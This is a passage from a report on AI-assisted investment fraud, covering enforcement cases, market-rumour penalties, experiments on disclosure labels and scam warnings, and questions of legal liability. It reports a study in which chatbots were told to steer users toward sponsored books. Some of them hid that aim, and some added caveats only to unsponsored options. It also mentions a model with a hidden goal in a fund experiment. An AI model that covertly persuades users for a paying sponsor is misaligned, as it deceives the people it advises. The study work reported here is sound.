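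The claim of 98% accuracy is implausible because anyone with such a system could get rich without recruiting strangers on WhatsApp. If they made one trade every trading day, gaining 1% when the signal was right and losing 1% when it was wrong, they would turn $1,000 into nearly $11,000 in a year.

Cryptoaiml also used an SEC filing to appear legitimate. Within 14 days of incorporating, its operators filed a Form D, a notice that a company is selling securities under an exemption from registration. The form listed an executive who does not appear to exist. The website then displayed the filing as proof that the SEC had certified the platform. Some investors sold employee stock options or retirement holdings to fund their trading. When they tried to withdraw money, they faced the same "frozen" accounts and demands for payment as Morocoin's victims.

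TSAI Pro offered to rent customers AI bots that would trade for them. Its customers lost more than $2.5 million, according to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The SEC alleges that no trading took place on either platform, which would mean the bots served only to attract customers.

Fraudsters used much the same method before AI became a standard part of the pitch. In September 2024, the SEC (2024) announced its first cases over fake cryptocurrency platforms that find victims through online relationships. The schemers had approached people on WhatsApp, LinkedIn and Instagram. In June, the SEC (2026) obtained a default judgment against four companies and two individuals in the case over one of the platforms, NanoBit.

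Fraudsters can also attract investors with claims of prestige that don't involve AI. Law360's *SEC Claims Crypto Firms' Bogus Filings Fueled $130M Scam* covers a suit against BG Wealth Sharing and the platform DSJ Exchange, which allegedly posed as the "world's largest hedge fund". The alleged losses were about ten times Cryptoaiml's. The two schemes could also have differed in how many people they contacted and for how long, so the larger losses don't show that posing as a hedge fund is more effective than invoking AI.

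The SEC's latest case of this type, filed on 19 November 2026, involves eight companies and more than $37 million. The scheme ran from August 2024 to May 2026, according to *SEC charges eight entities over alleged $37 million crypto fraud* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Fake Crypto Trading Platforms Took $37 Million Through Group Chats, SEC Says* (Stone, 2026) describes a familiar path from social media advertisements to chat groups with stock tips and then to fake platforms. Some victims saw forged SEC certificates.

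### Market rumours written with AI in China

Chinese law bans people from making up or spreading false information that disrupts financial markets, even if they make no money from it. As a result, Chinese authorities punish cases that would probably be too small for the SEC to pursue. Several of the 2026 cases involved text written with AI.

The best documented case concerns a producer of soda ash, a chemical used to make glass. The China Securities Journal's *用AI编造“小作文”，监管出手重罚* (2026) describes the regulator's decision on a 26-year-old investor in Sichuan province who used AI to turn online rumours about the company into articles for his account on a Baidu publishing platform. On 28 November 2023 he posted four similar articles falsely claiming that a boiler failure had stopped production for at least six months. Two days later he posted 13 more, falsely claiming that an earthquake had damaged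 the factory.

The 13 earthquake articles appeared within 42 minutes, about one every three and a half minutes. One person could hardly write that fast without AI or heavy copying. The extra articles did not always bring many extra readers. One of the four boiler articles got 1,749 of that batch's 2,061 views, while the most popular earthquake article got a third of its batch's 6,733.

The investor was trading soda-ash futures, contracts to buy or sell the chemical later at a fixed price, while he spread the rumours. He made about 85,000 yuan (roughly $12,000). In August 2026 the Sichuan securities regulator confiscated that profit and fined him 400,000 yuan.

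His profit is a poor measure of the articles' effect on the market. He argued that his gains had nothing to do with the false information. The regulator replied that any profit from trading while he was spreading the rumours counted as illegal gains, so it did not need to show that the articles had moved the price. The total of 8,794 views seems small for a national futures market, and other people were already spreading rumours about the company.

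Some investors asked the company about the rumours on a stock exchange website, and others reported the articles to the regulator's hotline. On 1 December, the day after the earthquake articles appeared, the company replied that production was normal (An, 2026, *四川一男子2年前用AI编造“小作文”被追查*).

Investors can also fake a market rumour with little or no AI. In an earlier case in the same market, in 2023, another investor took a real news story about the regulation of iron ore and replaced the key words with "soda ash". The regulator fined him 200,000 yuan, according to Wang (2026), in *重罚！用AI批量编造“小作文”获利八万五*. He produced one convincing fake, compared with the 17 that the Sichuan investor produced with AI.

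In a Beijing case, two people ran public accounts on the messaging app WeChat. In August 2025, one posted an article falsely claiming that a listed company had received large additional orders for chips. The other published a more dramatic rewrite of the article 20 hours later. Wang puts their gains at 119.83 and 173.70 yuan, less than $25 each. The Beijing regulator fined them 200,000 and 250,000 yuan.

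The evidence of AI use in that case came from the second person, who told the regulator that an AI tool had generated the text and asked for a lower penalty. The regulator refused. Someone who hopes AI will count as an excuse has a reason to exaggerate its role, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence in the Sichuan case.

The size of the fines doesn't show how much harm the articles did, either. The law sets a minimum fine of 200,000 yuan for anyone who spreads false information about securities and gains less than that amount, according to Yicai's *AI生成3000字股市谣言被处罚”上热搜，监管提醒AI不是“挡箭牌* (2026). The first person in the Beijing case therefore received the minimum fine, although it was about 1,700 times their gain.

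Yicai also describes a case in Nanbu, a county in Sichuan. In May 2026 a woman used a language model to write an article of about 3,000 Chinese characters that made misleading stock market predictions and misrepresented government policy. She posted it on the news app Toutiao to earn money from page views. The local police gave her an administrative penalty, which they did not specify, and the article was taken down.

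In September 2026 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) punished four people over a false rumour about a change in tax rates. One had used AI to write an article about it and was fined 200,000 yuan, the same as a financial blogger with a million followers, according to CCTV News's *编造、传播虚假信息 多人被证监会处罚* (2026). None of the four had made illegal gains.

| Case | What AI reportedly wrote | Gain to the person who used AI | Penalty for that person |
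|---|---|---|---|
| Soda ash, Sichuan | 17 articles | About 85,000 yuan | 400,000 yuan and loss of the gain |
| Chip orders, Beijing | A rewritten article | 173.70 yuan | 250,000 yuan and loss of the gain |
| Market forecast, Nanbu | An article of about 3,000 characters | Not reported | Unspecified police penalty |
| Tax rumour, CSRC | One article | None | 200,000 yuan |

Only the soda-ash investor is known to have traded on his rumour. The woman in Nanbu wanted page views, and the tiny sums in the Beijing case look more like advertising income than trading profits. When false market news takes little effort to write, a platform that pays for attention can therefore give people enough reason to post it, even if nobody plans to manipulate a price.

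These cases are a small sample. The CSRC dealt with 19 cases involving stock market rumours and similar misconduct in 2025, according to a headline listed with National Business Daily's *3年前用AI编造“小作文”获利8.5万，“95后”投资者被罚没48.5万* (2026). That figure covers rumours whether or not they were made with AI, and regulators surely miss many other cases.

### Stock pumps run through chat groups

Investment clubs on messaging apps also promote real stocks. In September 2026 the Singapore police warned of a resurgence of pump-and-dumps, with at least 21 cases reported since July. In one case, five people bought more than a million shares in a Hong Kong company on a supposed expert's recommendation. The price fell by almost 75% within a week, and together they lost more than HK$4.6 million (about US$590,000), according to AsiaOne's *'Pump-and-dump' stock market manipulation scams on the rise again* (2026).

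According to the police, accomplices pose as administrators or assistants, message victims privately and keep pressing them to buy. The police believe that the organisers pay these accomplices according to how many victims invest, which would explain why the groups ask members for proof that they have bought the shares: the accomplices need it to claim their payment. This arrangement suggests that people still did much of the persuading, although they could easily have used a language model to draft messages. AsiaOne's report doesn't mention AI.

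In the United States, too, FINRA warned that complaints about fraudulent investment groups on social media had begun rising sharply in late 2023. In July 2025 the FBI reported that complaints about "ramp-and-dump" stock fraud, another name for this kind of pump-and-dump, had risen by at least 300% compared with 2024. But a large percentage increase can start from a small number, and publicity about a scam prompts more victims to report it. The rise also doesn't show whether fraudsters had changed their tools or started more schemes.

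One of the largest recent cases involves Ostin Technology, a NASDAQ-listed Chinese maker of display components. In September 2025 US prosecutors charged its co-chief executive and a financial adviser with fraud. They allege that accomplices obtained shares cheaply, posed as investment advisers on social media to attract buyers, and sold the shares for more than $110 million. Shareholders have also sued, accusing the company of what an InvestmentNews headline calls a "deepfake-driven" pump-and-dump worth $950 million.

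The two amounts probably measure different things. The $950 million appears to be the fall in Ostin's market value, which is usually much larger than followers' losses. The deepfake claim comes from investors seeking damages and would need proof. If they are right, AI helped the fraudsters impersonate advisers people already trusted, much as it did in the Morocoin advertisements.

The SEC can also act before it knows who is responsible. Since September 2025 it has suspended trading in a series of small companies, including QMMM Holdings, a Hong Kong advertising business listed on NASDAQ. Its orders referred to possible manipulation through social media recommendations by unknown persons. A suspension stops more people from buying on these recommendations, but it also prevents those who already bought from selling. Investigators who don't yet know who made the recommendations are unlikely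 to know whether a language model wrote them.

### Why cases are a poor guide to how common AI is

US fraud law gives investigators a reason to record false claims about AI, but little reason to record whether a fraudster used AI to deceive investors. A false claim about an AI trading system is itself a deception, so it belongs in the SEC's complaint. The SEC would not need to prove that a fraudster used a chatbot to write the claim, because that would not make the claim any more false.

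If investigators record fake AI advertising more consistently than the use of AI to write messages, enforcement cases could make AI look like mostly an advertising gimmick even if most fraudsters use it every day. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 60 of 100 schemes used language models to write messages and 20 advertised fake AI. If investigators recorded the writing tool in one case out of ten but the advertising every time, the official record would include six schemes of the first type and 20 of the second.

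Gressel and colleagues' interviews about scam compounds suggest that the bias is real. Workers there used ChatGPT routinely, but a victim, or an investigator with only the victim's phone, would see little of that.

The FBI's count of complaints that mention AI may be skewed in the same direction, because a Morocoin investor would naturally mention AI signals or a club called AI Wealth.

Enforcement cases also come long after the conduct they concern. The soda-ash investor posted his articles in November 2023, the regulator opened its case in January 2026, and the penalty came that August. The SEC sued Cryptoaiml a year and a half after the alleged scheme ended. Much of the current record therefore concerns fraudsters who could use only the AI models of 2023 to early 2025, which were far less capable than today's.

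The cases also can't show whether AI made losses larger. Cryptoaiml's investors lost about $40,000 each on average, compared with at least $169,000 for those the SEC identified in the Morocoin case, even though both schemes advertised AI signals and blocked withdrawals in similar ways. When losses differ this much between two similar schemes, comparing a few frauds that used AI with a few that didn't would reveal very little. Researchers would need many schemes with similar targets and methods, and reliable records of which ones used a language model.

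## Do disclosures, labels and warnings protect investors?

The SEC usually sues after the money has gone, so a message that people read before they pay could prevent losses that a court case can't undo. Four messages might accompany an investment tip: "this is AI", "this is paid for", "the adviser has a conflict of interest" and "this looks like a scam". Only the scam warning is a judgement about the offer. The others describe who or what is behind it, which doesn't show whether the investment is any good. People can write scams without AI, and a paid advertisement can promote a sensible index fund.

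### Does an AI label make people more careful?

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha tested AI labels on financial advice with 285 American adults in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026). They wrote three versions of each piece of advice, with the same facts, figures and recommendation. One sounded like a neutral, analytical AI assistant, one like a certified financial planner, and one like an online forum post. Some participants saw correct labels, some saw none, and some saw labels that named the wrong source.

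Even without labels, people rated the planner's style above the AI style on eight of ten measures, including how much they would trust and rely on the advice. Correct labels made little difference. With a correct label, the AI-style advice scored 0.40 standard deviations higher for how well it fitted the situation than it did without one, but its other ratings did not change significantly.

False labels, which presented the AI-style advice as coming from a planner or a forum user, raised the same rating by 0.42. They also raised the overall quality score by 0.42, but correct labels did not raise that score. Fraudsters may therefore benefit from passing a chatbot off as a human expert. But participants only rated short texts and made no investments. With roughly 95 people per group, the experiment could also easily have missed smaller effects.

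Labels also failed to weaken political arguments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), a study by researchers at Stanford University, tested AI-written messages about public policies on Americans. The researchers told some readers that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

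This seems to conflict with a series of 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), the experiments had more than 3,000 participants, and trust fell even among those who already suspected AI use. Both results can be right, because readers can trust an author less and still find the argument convincing. In that case, disclosing AI use damages an honest adviser's reputation but does little to protect readers from a bad argument.

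Labels that warn of harm may work better than labels that disclose AI authorship. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a test in which both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that mentioned only AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the posts.

### A "Sponsored" label on a persuasive chatbot

The best test of disclosing paid promotion in an AI conversation involved e-books. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to be sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

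Some people used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models' instructions varied by group.

| Method of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
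| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Instructing the models to persuade had a very large effect, while moving from a search page to a chat had little effect by itself. The five models did not differ significantly.

Participants in the labelled group read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and they saw a "Sponsored" label beside those books. They were 5.7 percentage points less likely to choose a sponsored book than participants who saw no labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. Judging by the study's margins of error, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so the result doesn't show that labels are useless. But even a fall of 12 points would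 leave nearly half of participants choosing a sponsored book. The comparison is also a little less reliable because the labelled group took part in a separate round of the study, about two weeks later.

Participants who noticed a bias named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed nothing scored zero. The chatbot that hid its aim had a detection score of 9.5%, but the share of people who became suspicious of it was 14.6%. That chatbot also sold far fewer sponsored books than the one that promoted them openly.

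After the experiment, the researchers told everyone which books were sponsored and that the study was about persuasion. Participants could then reconsider whether to keep their book or take $1 instead. The share who kept it fell by about five percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had seen the "Sponsored" labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people had noticed the word without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. A label tells people that a book is sponsored, but they may still take the conversation about it for advice.

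### From free books to investments

About two-thirds of the participants took the $1 rather than the book they had just chosen, so most valued the book at less than a dollar. The chatbots were very good at swaying this low-stakes choice, but people may read a label more carefully when more money is at stake. Salvi and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to financial products.

Other differences between books and investments make the label look less adequate for investors. A reader can tell from a description whether a thriller sounds appealing, but no description reveals whether a small mining company's shares will rise, so investors depend more on the adviser. The researchers also picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were, on average, as good as the others. But a company may pay to have a fund recommended because the fund's high fees cover the payment.

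The chatbots' methods would also transfer easily to investment advice. They rarely invented facts. In the group without labels, they added caveats to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and described many of the alternatives flatly. Conversations with more of this one-sided treatment were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, but this is only a correlation because the researchers did not vary the tactics. An investment assistant could do the same by mentioning the risks of every fund except the sponsored one, and the customer would probably mistake the caveats for prudence.

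Repeating the Google DeepMind fund experiment with a group that knew about the model's hidden goal would answer much of the question.

### Can disclosing a conflict make advice worse?

An adviser may have a conflict of interest because they are paid to make a particular recommendation, own the stock, work for the company that runs the fund, or earn more when customers trade. The usual remedy is to disclose the conflict and let customers give the advice less weight.

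Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they knew participants would be told about the conflict. Participants who were told discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than those who were not told.

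The researchers offered two explanations. An adviser who expects the customer to discount a figure may inflate it to compensate, and an adviser who has given fair warning may feel entitled to exaggerate.

Results from later experiments are more mixed. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to comply, partly because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) reported the result stated in their title, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who were free to turn down a conflict often did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it, a benefit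 that the coin experiment could not have shown.

All of these advisers were human. Customers may feel less pressure to be polite to a chatbot, and a chatbot has no obvious need to feel that its exaggeration is fair. The book experiment gives a little evidence of this, since the models used nearly the same tactics with and without the "Sponsored" labels. The one notable change was that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A company could still instruct its chatbot to push harder once disclosure becomes compulsory.

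### What worked against financial influencers

The Ontario Securities Commission tested a conflict-of-interest disclosure on investment tips from "finfluencers", people who share financial advice on social media. In the experiment, 1,465 Canadians traded a fictional $10,000 over ten rounds. Between rounds, most saw posts promoting particular assets, according to Mondaq's *Joining the club*.

Six groups saw the posts. The first had no protection. The second saw a disclosure of the influencer's possible biases and conflicts. The third read a message beforehand that debunked misleading content ("prebunking"), and the fourth saw an example of misinformation with its flaws explained ("inoculation"). The fifth got a general risk warning when about to trade, and the sixth got the disclosure, the inoculation and the risk warning. Investment Executive's *Regulatory intervention can reduce finfluencer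 influence* gives the share of each group that bought a promoted asset. The last column below is calculated from those shares. It treats the difference in share between people who saw the posts without protection and people who saw no posts as the posts' full effect.

| Group | Bought a promoted asset | Share of the posts' effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| No posts | 8.3% | |
| Posts, no protection | 38.1% | 0% |
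| Risk warning | 36.3% | 6% |
| Conflict disclosure | 28.5% | 32% |
| All three combined | 21.7% | 55% |
| Prebunking | 21.3% | 56% |
| Inoculation | 20.3% | 60% |

The disclosure helped, but explaining the influencers' methods seems to have helped more. By the same calculation, the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment removed only about a seventh of the chatbot's effect. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but the influence of a conversation may be harder to reduce than that of a post.

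If the seven groups were the same size, each had about 209 people. With groups that small, the disclosure's benefit and the gap between disclosure and inoculation are both only just distinguishable from chance. The commission's investor website, GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca, gives lower rates of buying a promoted asset in the experiment, at 24% for people who saw posts and 7% for those who didn't. The 24% may include the protected groups. Both sets of figures are consistent with the site's conclusion that the effective messages removed about half of the posts' influence.

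The finfluencer trial measured how many people bought a tipped investment, but not whether the tip was bad. A message that makes people distrust every post will look effective on this measure even if it puts them off good advice.

### What "AI-enhanced" meant in the Ontario scam trial

The Ontario Securities Commission's 2024 scam trial is better on this point because the researchers decided which offers were fraudulent. The commission and the consultancy BIT Canada gave 2,010 Canadians a hypothetical $10,000 and a simulated social media feed with six offers. Three imitated legitimate investments: a fund from a large institution, a registered automated adviser and a popular cryptocurrency. The other three were scams. Participants had to invest the whole sum, and their pay depended partly on how their portfolios performed over a simulated year.

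One group saw conventional scams, with guaranteed returns, urgent deadlines and poor grammar. The other three saw "AI-enhanced" versions, which the researchers had changed in three different ways:

- **Fund.** Generative AI corrected the errors and made the text more attractive and persuasive.
- **Automated trading service.** The new post promoted an AI-driven trading algorithm.
- **Cryptocurrency.** An AI video tool produced a polished testimonial from a supposed industry expert.

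Participants in the trial put 22% more money into the AI-enhanced scams than into the conventional ones. But the fund and cryptocurrency posts used AI to carry out the fraud, while the trading post advertised AI as part of the offer, and the trial can't show how much each change contributed to the increase. The conventional scams were also deliberately clumsy, and a competent human copywriter might have improved them just as much. The trial is good evidence that polished scams attract more money than crude ones, and AI has made polished scams very cheap to produce.

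One of the groups with AI-enhanced scams read a regulator-style post before seeing the feed. The post gave an example of a scam and listed warning signs. Another group had a simulated browser tool that flagged suspicious offers in yellow or red and gave an estimated probability of fraud.

| Group | Average amount put into scams | Average portfolio after a simulated year |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional scams | $4,361 | $6,485 |
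| AI-enhanced scams | $5,328 | $5,373 |
| AI-enhanced scams, with advance education | $4,771 | $6,014 |
| AI-enhanced scams, with browser warnings | $3,682 | $7,266 |

Advance education reduced the amount people invested in AI-enhanced scams by 10%, and browser warnings reduced it by 31%. People who got the warnings invested less in AI-enhanced scams than unprotected people invested in scams without AI enhancement. The warnings therefore more than offset the extra investment that AI enhancement attracted, while education offset a little over half of it.

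Someone who split the money evenly between the six offers would have put $5,000 into scams. The unprotected group that saw the AI-enhanced versions put in slightly more. All the amounts were probably higher because participants had to invest everything, whereas real investors can keep their money in the bank.

### How good would a real warning tool have to be?

The simulated browser tool caught every scam, which no real detector will do, so the trial didn't measure what happens when a tool misses one. When some posts have warnings, people tend to believe the others more, whether or not they are accurate. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. Because of it, a scam that the tool missed might attract more money than it would have without the tool.

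The tool was designed to make one mistake, flagging a legitimate offer in yellow because it had one feature typical of scams. The commission's averages imply that this offer received about $1,060 per person, compared with an average of $1,230 for the scams in the same group and $2,630 for the two legitimate offers without a flag. The flagged offer may have been less appealing to begin with, but the result suggests that false alarms could seriously hurt small, honest companies. Participants also invested about as much in offers with yellow labels as in those with red ones, so they may have paid little attention to the stated level of risk.

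A warning's effect can also depend on who issues it. The commission cites an American experiment on false headlines in which warnings attributed to AI reduced people's intention to share by 22%, compared with 43% for warnings attributed to fact-checking journalists. Warnings from an AI scam detector might therefore be more effective if a regulator or bank issued them under its own name.

Education has a different weakness because people forget what they learn. In an American study by Burke and Kieffer (2021) that the commission also describes, educational videos reduced willingness to invest in fraudulent offers by 44%. The effect faded over six months, though a reminder strengthened it again. People with more financial knowledge, who probably needed the least help, benefited most.

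Warnings can also come after the first payment. From 2013 to 2017, the government of Western Australia monitored money transfers for signs of fraud and sent letters to people it thought were victims, explaining why. According to the commission, 73% of the senders who received a letter stopped sending money to the same places, and another 13% sent less. Some would have stopped anyway because they ran out of money or grew suspicious, so the letters did not cause the whole change. Still, this evidence comes from people spending their own money. A similar warning from a bank could reach members of an investment club whose WhatsApp conversations are inaccessible to a browser tool.

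### Which messages depend on the fraudster?

AI labels don't protect investors from fraudsters who leave them off. Labeling might even help those fraudsters, if people who are used to labels assume that an unlabeled message came from a human. The experiments above didn't test this, but Kapadia and colleagues' false labels show why it could matter. There is little evidence that such labels protect investors, even when everyone complies.

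Payment and conflict disclosures are more useful against people and companies that want to obey the law. A company that sells places in its chatbot's recommendations knows which ones it sold, so an auditor could check the labels against its accounts. Some stock promoters also disclose their conflicts, and in Hu and colleagues' study of stock spam, the emails that did so moved the market less than the others. But the operators of a fake exchange like Morocoin could falsely claim to have no conflicts.

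Specific scam warnings and education about fraudsters' methods have the best experimental support, and neither requires the fraudster's cooperation. But someone outside the scheme must recognise it and reach investors before they send money. This is feasible when the scheme uses a public advertisement or a bank transfer to a known fake platform, but much harder with a new memecoin whose price may collapse within minutes. Warnings would also do little for people who knowingly join announced cryptocurrency pumps.

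## Who is liable for AI-written investment promotion?

Someone who invents a takeover rumour will ignore disclosure rules unless a regulator, prosecutor or victim can hold them accountable. An AI-written stock tip may involve a person who profits from it, a person whose account posts it, a company that developed the model, and a platform that shows it to investors. Under US law, the liability of those who profit from the tip or post it depends heavily on what they knew and intended, which is hard to establish when a model generated the text.

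### The person who profits

Section 9 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans manipulative trading, including wash trades that create a false appearance of activity and any series of trades that moves a price in order to induce others to buy or sell. A promoter who trades in these ways breaks the rule whether a person or an AI writes the promotional posts.

Misleading promotion comes under Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule prohibits schemes to defraud and misleading statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that investors who sue under the rule must prove scienter, an intent to deceive. Lower courts also accept recklessness, which they typically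 define as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading buyers so obvious that the person must have been aware of it. A promoter who is honest but careless doesn't meet that definition.

Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter on sellers. Its text, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 77q*, bars anyone who offers or sells a security from obtaining money through an untrue or misleadingly incomplete statement of a material fact, and from engaging in deceptive business practices. The Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that the SEC needs to prove only negligence for these two offences. Most courts don't let investors bring their own suits under section 17(a), so the lower standard mainly helps the SEC.

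### Is it fraud to hide a plan to sell?

The central question in the Atlas Trading case, named after a Discord forum, is whether it is a crime for a promoter to praise a stock while secretly preparing to sell it, if the promoter says nothing false about the company. Prosecutors announced charges against eight men in December 2022, in the Department of Justice's *Eight Men Indicted for $114 Million Securities Fraud Scheme*. Together, the defendants had nearly 2 million followers, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Fraud Enforcement at Stake in Influencers’ Pump-and-Dump Appeal*. The government alleges that they bought stocks, implied in their posts that they were holding them for further gains, and secretly sold them to their followers.

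A Texas judge dismissed the indictment in March 2024. The federal fraud statutes protect money and property, and the Supreme Court had held in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) that depriving someone of useful information isn't enough to violate them. The judge reasoned that followers had received shares at the market price and had been denied only the truth about the defendants' plans.

The Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision on 2 October 2025 in *United States of America versus Edward Constantinescu* (2025). By then the Supreme Court had decided *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), about a contractor who lied to win public work. It held that a fraud is complete once someone obtains another person's money through a material lie, even if the victim gets something of equal value. The Atlas followers had allegedly spent money because of lies, so the government did not need to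 show that the shares were worth less than the followers had paid.

The court's ruling did not consider whether any post was false or material, because the defendants conceded for the appeal that the indictment adequately alleged deception. In *Case Status*, one defendant, Matlock, argues that remarks such as "holding" and "adding" concern only the speaker's own trading, and that a falsehood must concern the company to be material. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says the ruling also doesn't explain how a court should identify the "object" of a scheme.

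The case has returned to the trial court, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Edward Constantinescu et al*. One defendant, Daniel Knight, pleaded guilty in 2023. Matlock wrote in April 2026 that the case had a new judge and no trial date.

Juries in two other cases have treated lies about the speaker's own trading as fraud. On 1 June 2026, a Los Angeles jury convicted Andrew Left, who published stock commentary as Citron Research. In November 2018, Left had tweeted that Nvidia, then trading at about $144, would reach $165 before it fell to $120. Less than two hours later, he had sold, at around $150, everything he bought before the tweet, for a profit of at least $960,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*. Prosecutors did not rely on showing that his research was false, according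 to Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026).

The verdict may be thrown out. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reports that the jury acquitted Left on four counts and filled in an outdated form that included a charge not covered at trial.

In a civil case, the SEC (2021) alleged that Steven Gallagher, a penny stock promoter, urged his Twitter followers to buy stocks while he was selling them. The case depended on his failure to disclose those sales. A jury found him liable for fraud over all 31 stocks in the case, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Penny Stock Promoter ‘Alexander Delarge’ Liable to SEC for Fraud* (2025). Gallagher had no fiduciary duty to his followers, but the judge held that by choosing to tweet about stocks he owned, he took on a duty to tell the whole truth, including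 that he was selling, according to the New York Law Journal's *Your Word Is Your Bond* (2026).

A vague disclaimer may not be enough to avoid liability. Left's reports warned that he might trade at any time, but prosecutors argued that "may" was misleading because he knew that he would. The short seller Carson Block objects that the judge's jury instructions applied a rule for companies' share-offering documents to a commentator who owes readers no such duty. Block's firm, Muddy Waters, has nevertheless changed its disclaimer and now tells readers that it intends to start closing most, "possibly all", of its position on publication, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*.

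These cases matter for AI-written promotion because a persuasive post can contain only true facts about a company and still misrepresent the speaker. If a promoter uses a model to run 50 accounts that each claim to have "just bought more", every post misrepresents who is buying, even if the company figures are all correct.

### The person who posts

The account holder may be an influencer or freelancer with no shares to sell. Under section 17(b) of the Securities Act, the anti-touting provision, people who publicise a security for pay from its issuer, an underwriter or a dealer must disclose the payment and its amount, as PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §77q* explains. In 2022 the SEC brought a case against Kim Kardashian, who had marked a post about EthereumMax tokens "#ad" but had not disclosed that she was paid $250,000 for it. She settled for $1.26 million without admitting or denying the findings.

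The SEC generally doesn't have to prove scienter under section 17(b), so a freelancer gains little by explaining that a chatbot wrote the post and omitted the disclosure. Securities Lawyer 101's *Stock Promotion Message Boards* (2026) includes coordinated posting from several accounts among the practices it discusses under this provision. But a filing in an SEC proceeding points out that promoters need only disclose payment from an issuer, underwriter or dealer. Section 17(b) therefore doesn't cover an ordinary shareholder who hires someone to post, or who touts the shares without pay. Securities Lawyer 101 also warns that a proper payment disclosure doesn't protect a promoter who is secretly selling.

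If an investment promotion is false, liability under Rule 10b-5 depends partly on who "made" the statement. The Supreme Court held in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) that the maker is the person with ultimate authority over the statement's content and whether and how to communicate it. The Court compared the maker to a speaker who delivers a speech written by someone else. A model that drafts a promotion is like the speechwriter, and the person who decides to post it is the maker.

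People who aren't the maker of a false statement can still be liable for spreading it. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), a banker emailed investors false claims that his boss had supplied. The Supreme Court held that he took part in a fraudulent scheme by sending them with intent to defraud. Someone who knowingly forwards false claims written by a model therefore can't escape liability by naming the model as the author.

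### Rules in the European Union and China

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires less proof of the speaker's state of mind. Under article 12, a person who spreads false or misleading signals about a financial instrument commits manipulation if they knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false or misleading. The article also covers much of what prosecutors allege in the Atlas case. Commentators manipulate the market if they take a position, voice an opinion in the media and profit from the opinion's effect on the price without properly disclosing the conflict of interest.

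Article 20 requires people who produce or spread investment recommendations to take reasonable care to present them objectively and to disclose their interests. A one-sided promotion could breach this duty even if every statement in it is true.

China's ban on false market information applies even to people who don't trade. According to Yicai, the fine is one to ten times the person's gain if that gain is at least 200,000 yuan, and up to 2 million yuan if it is smaller. American rumour cases usually involve trading. The SEC's *Milan V. Patel* (2025), for example, concerns a scheme that spread more than 100 false rumours and made millions of dollars from them.

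Chinese regulators judged users by what they did with AI-written text, so they rejected the defence that AI had written it. In the Beijing chip-order case, the second writer argued that failing to check the AI tool's text showed no malice. The regulator answered that the rewrite had added exaggerations, and that someone who ran an influential account should have realised it would disrupt the market.

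The soda-ash investor in Sichuan also denied fault. The regulator held that making up and publishing several articles without verifying them showed obvious intent, according to JRJ's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026). Bai Yaohua, a lawyer interviewed for that article, says an AI tool has no legal personality, so its user bears the consequences.

An American court would more likely treat publishing something unchecked as recklessness or negligence than as "intent". The Beijing regulator reasoned that the writer should have realised the effect, which is close to a negligence test. Still, both people did more than innocently repeat a single error, since one made a rumour more dramatic and the other posted a string of similar articles while trading.

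### When an agent invents the claim

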